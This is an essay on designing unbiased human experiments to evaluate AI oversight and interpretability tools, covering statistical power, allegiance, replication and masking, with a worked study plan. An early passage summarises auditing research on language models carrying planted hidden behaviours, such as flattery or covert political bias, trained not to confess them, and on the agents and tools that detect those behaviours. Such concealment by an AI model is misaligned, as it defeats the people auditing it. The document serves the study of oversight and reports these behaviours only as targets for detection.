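Human auditing games are poorly suited to comparing tools. If 75% of teams succeed with a tool and 40% succeed without it, a study would need about 30 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 160 person-hours per team, those 60 teams would need 9,600 hours of expert work, and no team could play the same game again.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives similar reasons for replacing people with language models. Its agent solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so they warn that the figures may be unrepresentative. They add that the agents sometimes struggle in ways people would not, such as losing track during a long investigation.

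Sheshadri and colleagues later built a shared collection of 56 models, each with one planted behaviour, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one, and two ways of training the model not to admit it ($14\times2\times2=56$). An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour each time. Another language model decided whether any guess was right.

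With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool used a second model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

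Each tool's score is based on 896 attempts, but there were only 14 behaviours, and the researchers had used 12 of the models to develop the tools. The agent also ignored some of its tools, and it never used a simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the attempts that offered one. A human study should likewise record whether overseers use the tool, because an unused tool can produce the same result as a useless one.

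The main advantage of a shared collection is that somebody else has chosen the faults, so a team that tests a new tool on all 56 models cannot favour the faults its tool reveals. But the paper describes all 14 behaviours, so an overseer who has read it is no longer masked, and later language models may have been trained on it. All the models in the main test also derive from a single base model. It would help if the organisation behind such a collection kept some models unpublished and tested other teams' tools on them, although it would have to pay for the computing and keep their faults secret.

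### Allegiance

A second team can also help by representing the rival method. Psychotherapy researchers have long worried about allegiance, a therapist's or researcher's belief that a particular treatment is best. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* explains that psychotherapy trials cannot be double-blind because therapists know which treatment they are giving. It lists several ways allegiance could affect a result, including poor training of therapists, a researcher's enthusiasm for one treatment, and failure to publish disappointing findings.

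Comparisons of debate with consultancy have the same difficulty, and the people who train the judges usually know which method they hope will win.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) examined trials that compared humanistic therapy with other kinds. In a high proportion of these trials, the researchers' allegiance was against humanistic therapy, and the version patients received often did not qualify as a genuine treatment. The review cites an earlier study in which a humanistic therapy for depression was as effective as other treatments once the analysis controlled for allegiance. It does not describe allegiance as deliberate distortion.

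A correlation between researchers' allegiance to a treatment and their results does not prove bias. They may favour the treatment because it did well in earlier trials, in which case it would also do well in their own. The poor quality of the rival treatment is more direct evidence of a problem, because a reader can check it without guessing what the researchers believed.

The review suggests allegiance-controlled trials, in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise it. In an oversight study, supporters of open consultancy would train its judges as well as tune its prompts. A third party should run the sessions. The main expense is finding and paying the second group, and the comparison may become less tidy because each side will want its own interface.

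### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration goes further, because researchers who disagree design a joint study and publish the result whoever turns out to be right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with critics who did not address each other's arguments. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the participants first identify where they disagree and agree on what evidence would settle it. For *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, for example, the researchers behind a disputed finding worked with two critics and an impartial referee. The two sides preregistered competing expectations for four hypotheses.

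An oversight study could do the same. Suppose supporters of debate predict that it will beat open consultancy by at least eight percentage points, and critics predict an advantage of at most two. By the earlier sample size calculation, a study with 32 judges and 20 sessions each has a margin of error of about seven points, so its result could easily be consistent with both predictions. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 170 judges. A team working alone might never make this calculation, because it only has to show that the difference is not zero.

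Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. The scholars reported mostly minor personal conflicts, more work at the start than in ordinary collaborations, and high-quality results. Scholars whose collaborations collapsed early may be missing from the sample, so the average experience could be worse than these reports suggest.

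Adversarial collaborations remain rare. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out that both sides have to want one, and that one or two experiments will not settle a decade-long debate. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* adds that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a test that misses the main point. In oversight research, for example, both sides might agree to use exam questions because the answers are known, even though they disagree about questions that no human judge can check.

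A less demanding option is to have an outside critic look for errors before data collection begins. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* calls such critics red teams too, although they look for flaws in the study rather than the model. In a few days, a critic could find a weak comparison condition while there is still time to fix it.

### Repeating a study with new people

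Repeating a study elsewhere tests every part of it at once, so it can expose problems nobody thought of. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats of those 97 were significant. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 repeats should have been significant. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

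Oversight research may replicate better or worse than those 2008 psychology studies did. But it has similar incentives to publish positive results and similarly small samples, so a sensible team would plan for an effect about half as large as the published one. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If an earlier study found a gain of ten points, the team would need about 128 judges instead of the 32 in the previous calculation.

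A single failed repeat may also be due to chance. Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate in their experiment with humans, with a p-value of 0.04. Even if the true advantage equals the one they measured, a repeat of the same size would have only about a 54% chance of a significant result. If the true advantage is half as large, the chance is about 18%. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore compare the two estimates and their margins of error, not just check whether the second is significant.

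### Human evaluations that nobody could repeat

To repeat a study, researchers need to know how it was done. The ReproHum project set out to repeat studies in which people had rated the output of language-processing systems. These studies are similar to oversight studies, and some evaluate explanations. Reiter (2023) reports in *Unresponsive authors and experimental flaws* that none of the project's 116 candidate papers contained enough information to recreate the experiment under similar conditions. Most authors were unable or unwilling to supply the missing details.

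Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that just 13% of the papers were suitable for a repeat. For the rest, the project could not obtain enough information, or the experiment would have been too difficult to run again. The researchers then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected, which made repeating those experiments questionable. Thomson, Reiter and Belz describe several kinds of flaw in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. Some teams had loaded the wrong system's output for people to evaluate, some had excluded participants or answers ad hoc, and some had reported numbers incorrectly.

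All of these flaws can occur without a biased experimenter, but researchers are more likely to search for a coding error when a result disappoints them, so even innocent mistakes can end up favouring the hypothesis. A second team that rebuilds the experiment might discover that the original program displayed the wrong output, which masked scoring and preregistration would not catch.

Because of the flaws, Belz and colleagues dropped their plan to copy each experiment exactly. They decided instead to correct and standardise each one, then have it repeated twice. This design is sensible for oversight research too. If two teams run the same corrected version, the difference between their results shows how much results vary with the team and its participants. The difference between their average and the original result also reflects the corrections and any bias in the original.

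The repeats that took place had mixed results. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) found "worryingly low" agreement with the originals in both scores and conclusions. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which repeated an evaluation of explanations for fact-checking, supported the original conclusions. The original authors assisted with *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated an evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors. Such help can supply missing details, but it can also pass on the authors' expectations, so the two teams should communicate in writing and publish the exchange.

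A team can check with little effort whether others could repeat its study by sending the instructions, code and materials to a colleague elsewhere and having her try to run three participants without asking the team anything. If she wants to ask a question, the description is missing something. The team should also save everything the AI system produced, because companies withdraw old models. Nobody can repeat a live conversation with a withdrawn model, but new judges can still read a stored debate.

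### Did the second team lack skill?

When a repeat fails, the original authors often reply that the second team did not know how to run the study. This is sometimes true, and hard to refute after the fact because two teams always differ in some way. Psychologists have therefore tested the claim directly.

In the 100 repeated studies, success was barely correlated with the experience and expertise of the original team (−0.07) or the repeating team (−0.10). With 97 studies, the margin of error is about 0.2, so any benefit of expertise was at most weak. But the repeating teams chose studies that matched their interests, so few were complete novices.

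In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe a project that repeated an experiment which had found that Americans who thought about their own death became more favourable to a pro-American essay. The organisers randomly assigned half of 21 laboratories to follow a procedure developed with several of the original authors, and the other half to design their own from the published description, without expert advice. Neither group found the effect. Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, reports that one of the planned analyses, with 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories, gave an overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

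This is limited evidence about skill, because even perfect advice cannot produce an effect that does not exist. The project therefore could not test whether the original authors' involvement matters when the effect is real. It does show that their involvement was not enough to produce the effect in this case. Lakens describes other large repeats in which the original authors approved the design and the effect still failed to appear. For the study on death, at least one original author had objected to the timing of the repeat, just before and after the 2016 US election, so some room for dispute remained even with the original authors involved.

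In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) chose ten of the psychology replications whose designs the original authors had objected to before data collection. If poor design explained the failures to replicate, these were among the most likely cases. The researchers revised each procedure, had experts review it, and ran both versions in several laboratories. A typical study had about 1,280 participants in total. The median effect was a correlation of 0.04 with the unrevised procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

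Large repeats can succeed. In a *Registered Replication Report* on another experiment about thoughts of death, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found the original effect. Together, these projects are a strong reason to doubt the skill objection when no evidence supports it, at least for experiments like these.

Participants in an oversight study may need skill, whereas in the psychology experiments only the researchers needed it and participants just had to respond naturally. The skill objection is therefore more credible for oversight studies, but it also changes the claim. If a tool works only for people with a year of experience, the researchers should say so.

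### Separating skill from expectation

Let $G(s,e)$ be the gain from a tool, with $s=1$ if the overseers are skilled and $e=1$ if they know what the tool's authors know and hope for. The authors measure $G(1,1)$ on themselves. A second team that recruits untrained outsiders measures $G(0,0)$. The difference between the two results is

$$G(1,1)-G(0,0)=\underbrace{[\,G(1,0)-G(0,0)\,]}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{[\,G(1,1)-G(1,0)\,]}_{\text{expectation}}$$

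Suppose the authors gain 25 percentage points with the tool and untrained outsiders gain 5. The authors will attribute the 20-point difference to skill, and their critics will attribute it to expectation. Refuting either explanation requires $G(1,0)$, the gain for people who are skilled but masked. If that gain is 22 points, skill accounts for 17 points of the difference and expectation for 3. If it is 8 points, skill accounts for 3 and expectation for 17.

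To measure it, the second team trains outsiders to a fixed standard, set by a test. The test should check whether people can operate the tool and read its display correctly, for example by having them describe 20 practice displays. It should not check whether they can use the tool to find faults, since that would favour the tool. The authors take the test before anyone else, and their average score becomes the pass mark, which makes it harder for them to object to the standard later.

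Someone who did not build the tool trains the participants with recorded lessons. Each trainee practises until she passes, and learns the comparison interface to an equivalent standard. The team reports how many people gave up, because the results apply only to those who finished.

Overseers who pass the test are split at random into two groups. The masked group knows the tools only by neutral names and is not told what faults the models have or what result anyone expects. The informed group is told everything the authors knew, as in the masked rerun proposed for SHIFT. Because both groups passed the same test and were assigned at random, a difference in their gains measures the effect of that information. This design does not separate the effect of knowing the faults from the effect of knowing the expected result. That would require a third group that is told only the expected result.

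If the authors still do much better than the informed outsiders, they may have skills the test did not cover, or they may care more.

Under the earlier assumptions, with 20 sessions per person, half with each display, about 22 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an expectation effect of 17 points. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 63 per group. At ten minutes per session, two hours of training each and $25 an hour, the larger study would cost about $16,800 in wages. If that is too much, the team can train and mask one group of outsiders and leave out the informed group. A large gain in that group would show that the tool works without the authors' knowledge or hopes. A small gain would be harder to interpret, but the authors could no longer blame it on a lack of training.

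## A complete design for a team of three

This illustrative plan uses an invented team and tool. The costs and variances are also invented unless a source is named. The tool draws heat maps for image classifiers, and its makers hope the maps help people notice spurious cues.

One member, the builder, makes the tool. The commissioner writes a description of the faults and pays an outsider to plant them. The session lead recruits the overseers and answers their questions without knowing any of the faults.

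### The models

The outsider trains 18 classifiers, 12 with a planted cue and 6 without. The commissioner's description names four kinds of cue: a small tag, a background, a texture covering the whole image, and an everyday object that happens to be in the picture. The outsider chooses three cues of each kind without consulting the team. The sealed test set consists of the models, the images that overseers will see with them, and the answer key. A precedent is *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), where entrants worked on 12 known faults and also had to guess 4 secret ones, which the organisers revealed only afterwards.

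The outsider checks that each model learned its cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did, but with a lower threshold than their 85%. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an image classifier, including four triggered by ordinary objects such as a fork or a doughnut. They thought these four might be the most realistic, but the objects triggered the wrong answer in only 31% to 43% of images, so a threshold of 85% would have excluded them all. In the illustrative plan, the outsider therefore accepts a faulty model if the cue changes at least 30% of its answers, and a clean one if no cue on the list changes more than 5%. The lower threshold admits weaker faults, which are probably harder to find.

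The outsider also shows each clean model with images that contain a cue it ignores, so that the images alone do not reveal the faults. For every model, half of the images contain the cue and half do not.

### The sessions

The outsider divides the models into three sets of six. Each set has one model with each kind of fault and two clean models. Twenty overseers inspect each set, working alone and online. A program matches them in pairs. For each pair, it randomly splits the six models into two groups of three, with two faulty models in each group. One member of the pair gets the tool for one group and a placebo explanation for the other, and the other member gets the reverse. Half the overseers start with the tool.

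Each of the 60 overseers therefore inspects six models, three with the tool and three with the placebo. This gives 120 inspections of faulty models and 60 of clean models in each condition. Every model gets ten inspections with the tool and ten with the placebo.

For each model, the overseer says whether the model relies on a cue it should not use and, if so, names the cue. A "yes" counts as a detection only if masked scorers accept the named cue as correct. Overseers know that some models may be faulty, but not how many, and they get no feedback until the end.

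### Power before and after allowing for variation

Suppose that overseers detect 40% of faults with the placebo and 60% with the tool. If all 240 verdicts on faulty models were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{120}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{120}}=0.063$$

The expected difference is 3.16 standard errors, and a two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The power is $\Phi(3.16-1.96)\approx0.88$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve below $z$.

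The baseline of 40% is plausible but uncertain. Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 people to pick the planted trigger from eight options using various tools. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got people above 50% on average. But choosing from a list is easier than naming a cue unaided.

The 20-point gain is optimistic. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that shows users which concepts it has detected in an email. On emails that the classifier got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. If the heat maps added only 13 points, the power would be about 53%.

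The calculation also assumes that the tool helps every overseer equally and works equally well on every fault. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show how to drop that assumption when a study samples both people and the items they respond to. Adapted to this plan, their formula gives the variance of the measured difference as

$$\frac{2s^2}{120}+\frac{\omega_O^2}{60}+\frac{\omega_F^2}{12}$$

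Here $s^2$ is the variance of a single verdict (at most 0.24 in this example), and $\omega_O$ and $\omega_F$ are the standard deviations of the tool's benefit across overseers and across faults, respectively. An overseer's general skill cancels out, as in the earlier calculation for judges who serve in both conditions, and so does a fault's general difficulty.

The last term poses the greatest risk because it is divided by only 12. If the tool raises detection from 40% to 80% for half of the faults and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is still 20 points, but $\omega_F$ is 20 points too. If it raises detection from 40% to 100% for a third of them and does nothing for the rest, $\omega_F$ is about 28. Such uneven results are realistic. In the experiment by Casper and colleagues, none of the tools helped people find the faults that changed the style of the whole image.

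The main analysis is a t-test on the differences in detection between the tool and the placebo, one for each of the 12 faults. It treats the faults as a sample, but estimating the spread of the differences from only 12 values reduces its power somewhat.

| Variation in benefit between overseers | Variation in benefit between faults | Power if the team knew the variances | Power with the t-test on 12 faults |
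|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88% | 82% |
| 10 points | None | 87% | 80% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 81% | 73% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 64% | 56% |
| 10 points | 28 points | 49% | 42% |

The ordinary test of two proportions would be a poor choice for the team, despite its nominal power of 88%, because it ignores variation between faults. If the tool had no benefit on average and its effect varied between faults by 20 points, the test would give a false positive about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring variation between items can seriously inflate false positives, and they suspect that many failed replications come from it.

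Adding overseers raises power only up to a limit. In the row with 20-point variation between faults, doubling the overseers to 120 raises power from 56% to about 70%. Doubling the faults to 24 with the same number of inspections also raises it to about 70%, and doubling both raises it to about 88%. With 28-point variation, even an unlimited number of overseers would leave power near 62%. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) found a similar limit in experiments on how people produce words. With 20 items, power in the online experiments stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. For one of the two effects studied, 90 items and 45 participants were enough for 80% power.

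This study can therefore reliably detect only large effects. If the benefit varies by 10 points between overseers and between faults, the smallest average gain it can detect with 80% power is about 22 points. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to report this kind of figure. Recchia and colleagues planned their experiment with 106 freelancers to have 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points.

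A stricter significance level would also reduce power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005. At that level, the simple calculation gives a power of 64% instead of 88%, and restoring 88% would take about 97 overseers. A small team could reasonably keep the 0.05 level and call any result between 0.005 and 0.05 provisional.

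### False alarms

A false alarm is a "yes" on a clean model, whatever cue the overseer names. The false-alarm measure is the false-alarm rate with the tool minus the rate with the placebo. If overseers raise false alarms on 25% of clean models in each condition, this difference has a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points. The study can therefore detect a tool that makes people suspicious of nearly everything, but it cannot show that the tool causes no extra false alarms.

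The plan keeps detection as the main outcome and always reports false alarms beside it. Subtracting false alarms from detections would be fairer to a cautious overseer, but there are so few clean models that power would drop to about 51%, even in the simple calculation. Requiring overseers to name the right cue gives some protection against those who accuse every model, because they must still say what is wrong with each one.

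### Timetable and stopping rule

| Weeks | Work | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The team writes the description of faults, the scoring rule and the analysis, and tries the interface on six outsiders with practice faults | The pilot data stay out of the results |
| 4 | The builder freezes the tool, and the team registers the plan | The outsider has not yet seen the tool |
| 5–8 | The outsider trains, checks and seals the models, then runs the frozen tool on them | Nobody on the team sees the models or the maps |
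| 9–11 | The overseers complete their sessions | The session lead sees who has finished, but no verdicts |
| 12 | Two paid scorers judge the named cues | The scorers know the cues but not the conditions |
| 13 | The commissioner runs the analysis once | The conditions are labelled P and Q until it is finished |
| 14–16 | The team writes the paper and publishes the data | Nothing |

Recruitment stops when 60 overseers have finished or at the end of week 11, whichever comes first, and nobody looks at the results before then. Bogani and colleagues similarly recruited in batches until they reached their target, and before then they checked only whether people met the exclusion criteria, not how they had performed.

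The first six sessions are a technical test. If the software fails, the team repairs it and replaces those six people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered study that similarly released 20 places before opening the other 380. Its appendix lists each departure from the plan with the reason. For example, the researchers had planned to exclude people who failed a "comprehension check" but had not defined the check, and they cut a bonus to $0.50 to save money. The team should keep such a list from the first day, because small changes are easy to forget by week 14.

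The team excludes any overseer who fails both attention checks and assigns a replacement to the same models and conditions. Because every overseer works in both conditions, each exclusion removes the same number of verdicts from both. Studies with separate groups can lose more people from one condition than from the other. Bogani and colleagues, for example, excluded 209 of 551 people from their second experiment, and the numbers differed between conditions.

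The team also needs a rule for mistakes in the material. Bogani and colleagues discovered after data collection that one email had been shown with the wrong concepts. They removed its 91 verdicts and reported that keeping them would not have changed the results. In this design, the outsider decides whether a model was displayed incorrectly, without knowing how overseers did on it, and the team reports the results with and without that model.

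### What each result would allow the team to write

The team writes its possible conclusions before it has any data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a similar exercise, a table of what researchers can and cannot conclude from each kind of validity.

| Result | Sentence it would license |
|---|---|
| Detection rises significantly, with no clear rise in false alarms | "Outside overseers named more planted cues of these four kinds with the tool than with an uninformative map. We could not rule out a moderate rise in false alarms." |
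| Detection and false alarms both rise significantly | "Overseers named more planted cues with the tool, but they also accused more sound models." |
| No significant difference, and the interval includes 20 points | "The study could not tell whether the tool helps." |
| No significant difference, and the whole interval is below 20 points | "Any average benefit on faults like these is probably smaller than the 20 points we planned for." |
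| Detection falls significantly | "Overseers named fewer planted cues with the tool than with an uninformative map." |

The team would report the estimate and its 95% confidence interval with each sentence. The sentences don't cover natural faults, because the study has none. They also don't cover whether the tool is better than no explanation, because the study compares it with a placebo that could distract people. A team that wants to make that claim needs a third condition, with 120 more inspections of faulty models.

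### Which safeguards to pay for

If a session with training takes an hour and a half, the overseers work 90 hours in total. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study of explanations with 320 participants, paid the equivalent of $24.40 an hour. At that rate the overseers cost about $2,200, though engineers who debug classifiers for a living would charge more. Two scorers need about ten hours between them, which costs $250. The largest expense is the outsider, who costs $4,800 for two weeks of work at an assumed $60 an hour, plus the cost of computing.

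The table ranks the safeguards from cheapest to most expensive. The sizes come from the evidence and examples given earlier, and several are rough.

| Safeguard | Extra cost | Bias it guards against | Possible size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every rejected fault and every departure from the plan | A few hours | None directly, but readers can correct for selection | Depends on what the team left out |
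| Neutral names for the displays and no live contact | A few hours | Expectancy effects | Perhaps 20 points face to face, probably much less online |
| Preregistration | About three days | Choosing the analysis afterwards | False positives rise from 5% to between 9% and 14% with one free choice |
| Placebo explanation | About a week | Extra effort or hope from having any display | Small for detection, larger for ratings |
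| Masked scoring | $250 and a day | Observer bias | 4 to 11 points |
| Outside overseers | $2,200 | The authors' knowledge and hopes | Unknown, possibly the whole gain |
| Faults from an outsider | $4,800 and four weeks | Choosing faults that suit the tool | 18 points in the earlier example |

*Reporting animal research*, a guide to reporting rules for animal experiments, cites reviews in which a lack of safeguards such as randomisation and masking, taken together, contributed to inflating effects by as much as 30% to 45%. If that carried over to this study, a true gain of 14 points could appear as 20.

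A team that can pay for only two safeguards should choose the two most expensive, the outside overseers and the outsider's faults, even though masked scoring probably removes the most bias per dollar. Nobody can repair these two parts of the study afterwards. If the builder knew the faults while she was designing the tool, or inspected the models herself, no later analysis can remove the effect of what she knew. But another team can score the written answers again a year later without knowing the conditions. The other safeguards mostly take time, so the team can have them anyway.

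A team without $4,800 could trade with another laboratory, each planting faults for the other. This takes two weeks of someone's time, and both sides have a reason to do it properly. Reducing the number of faults would be a poor way to save money or time, because the study's statistical power depends heavily on that number.

### A statement of who knew what

Readers cannot judge any of this from the words "double-blind". *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a survey in which the researchers behind such trials gave 15 different meanings for the term, and most believed theirs was the usual one. The review identifies up to 11 groups of people in a trial who might need blinding. Naming the people and stating what each one knew is clearer.

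Several existing forms ask for parts of this. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a template for studies in which people evaluate language systems, asks whether any of the evaluators were authors and whether the authors already knew them. *Reporting animal research* asks who knew the group assignments during allocation, the experiment, outcome assessment and analysis. One of its examples identifies investigators by their initials. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* recommends describing the masking precisely in the preregistration, and mentions a fellow student as an example of a participant who may know too much.

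For the team of three, the statement could read as follows, with invented initials and dates:

> A.K. built the tool and froze it on 3 March. She knew the four kinds of cue, but saw no model before the analysis was complete. B.L. wrote the description of faults and ran the analysis with coded conditions. He did not know which models were faulty until 5 May. D.R., who works elsewhere and was paid by the hour, planted the faults, sealed the models on 31 March, and only then saw the tool. C.M. ran the sessions. She knew the hypothesis, but not the faults or any overseer's condition. None of the 60 overseers knew the authors. They knew that some models might be faulty, but not which display was new. Two paid scorers knew the cues but not the conditions. D.R. rejected five models that failed the registered check, and the appendix lists them.

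A referee can check this in about ten minutes by asking, for each person, whether and how that person's knowledge could have affected the result. A.K. knew the four kinds of cue, so she could have tuned the tool to them. The referee would ask when A.K. received the description and what she changed between then and 3 March. If the tool changed a lot, the result may apply only to those four kinds of cue.

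D.R. knew every fault and later ran the tool, so she could have dropped models that the tool displayed badly. The referee checks the published hash against the sealed files and confirms that the five rejected models failed the registered test. The referee then asks how many overseers dropped out in each order of conditions, which the statement leaves out.

Suppose the team had instead written in the statement that C.M. scored the answers because one of the scorers withdrew, and that she had seen the condition labels. The referee could ask for two new people to score the published answers without seeing the labels, and for the team to report both results, instead of rejecting the paper or assuming that C.M. was biased. If the gain fell from 20 points to 12, the paper should lead with the 12-point gain.

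A complete statement does not make a study good. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) likewise say that they do not intend their checklist for randomised trials as a measure of quality. A team could honestly report that the builder chose the faults, inspected the models and scored the answers. The referee would then know that the result shows what the builder can do with her own tool, and could ask the team to say so in the title.
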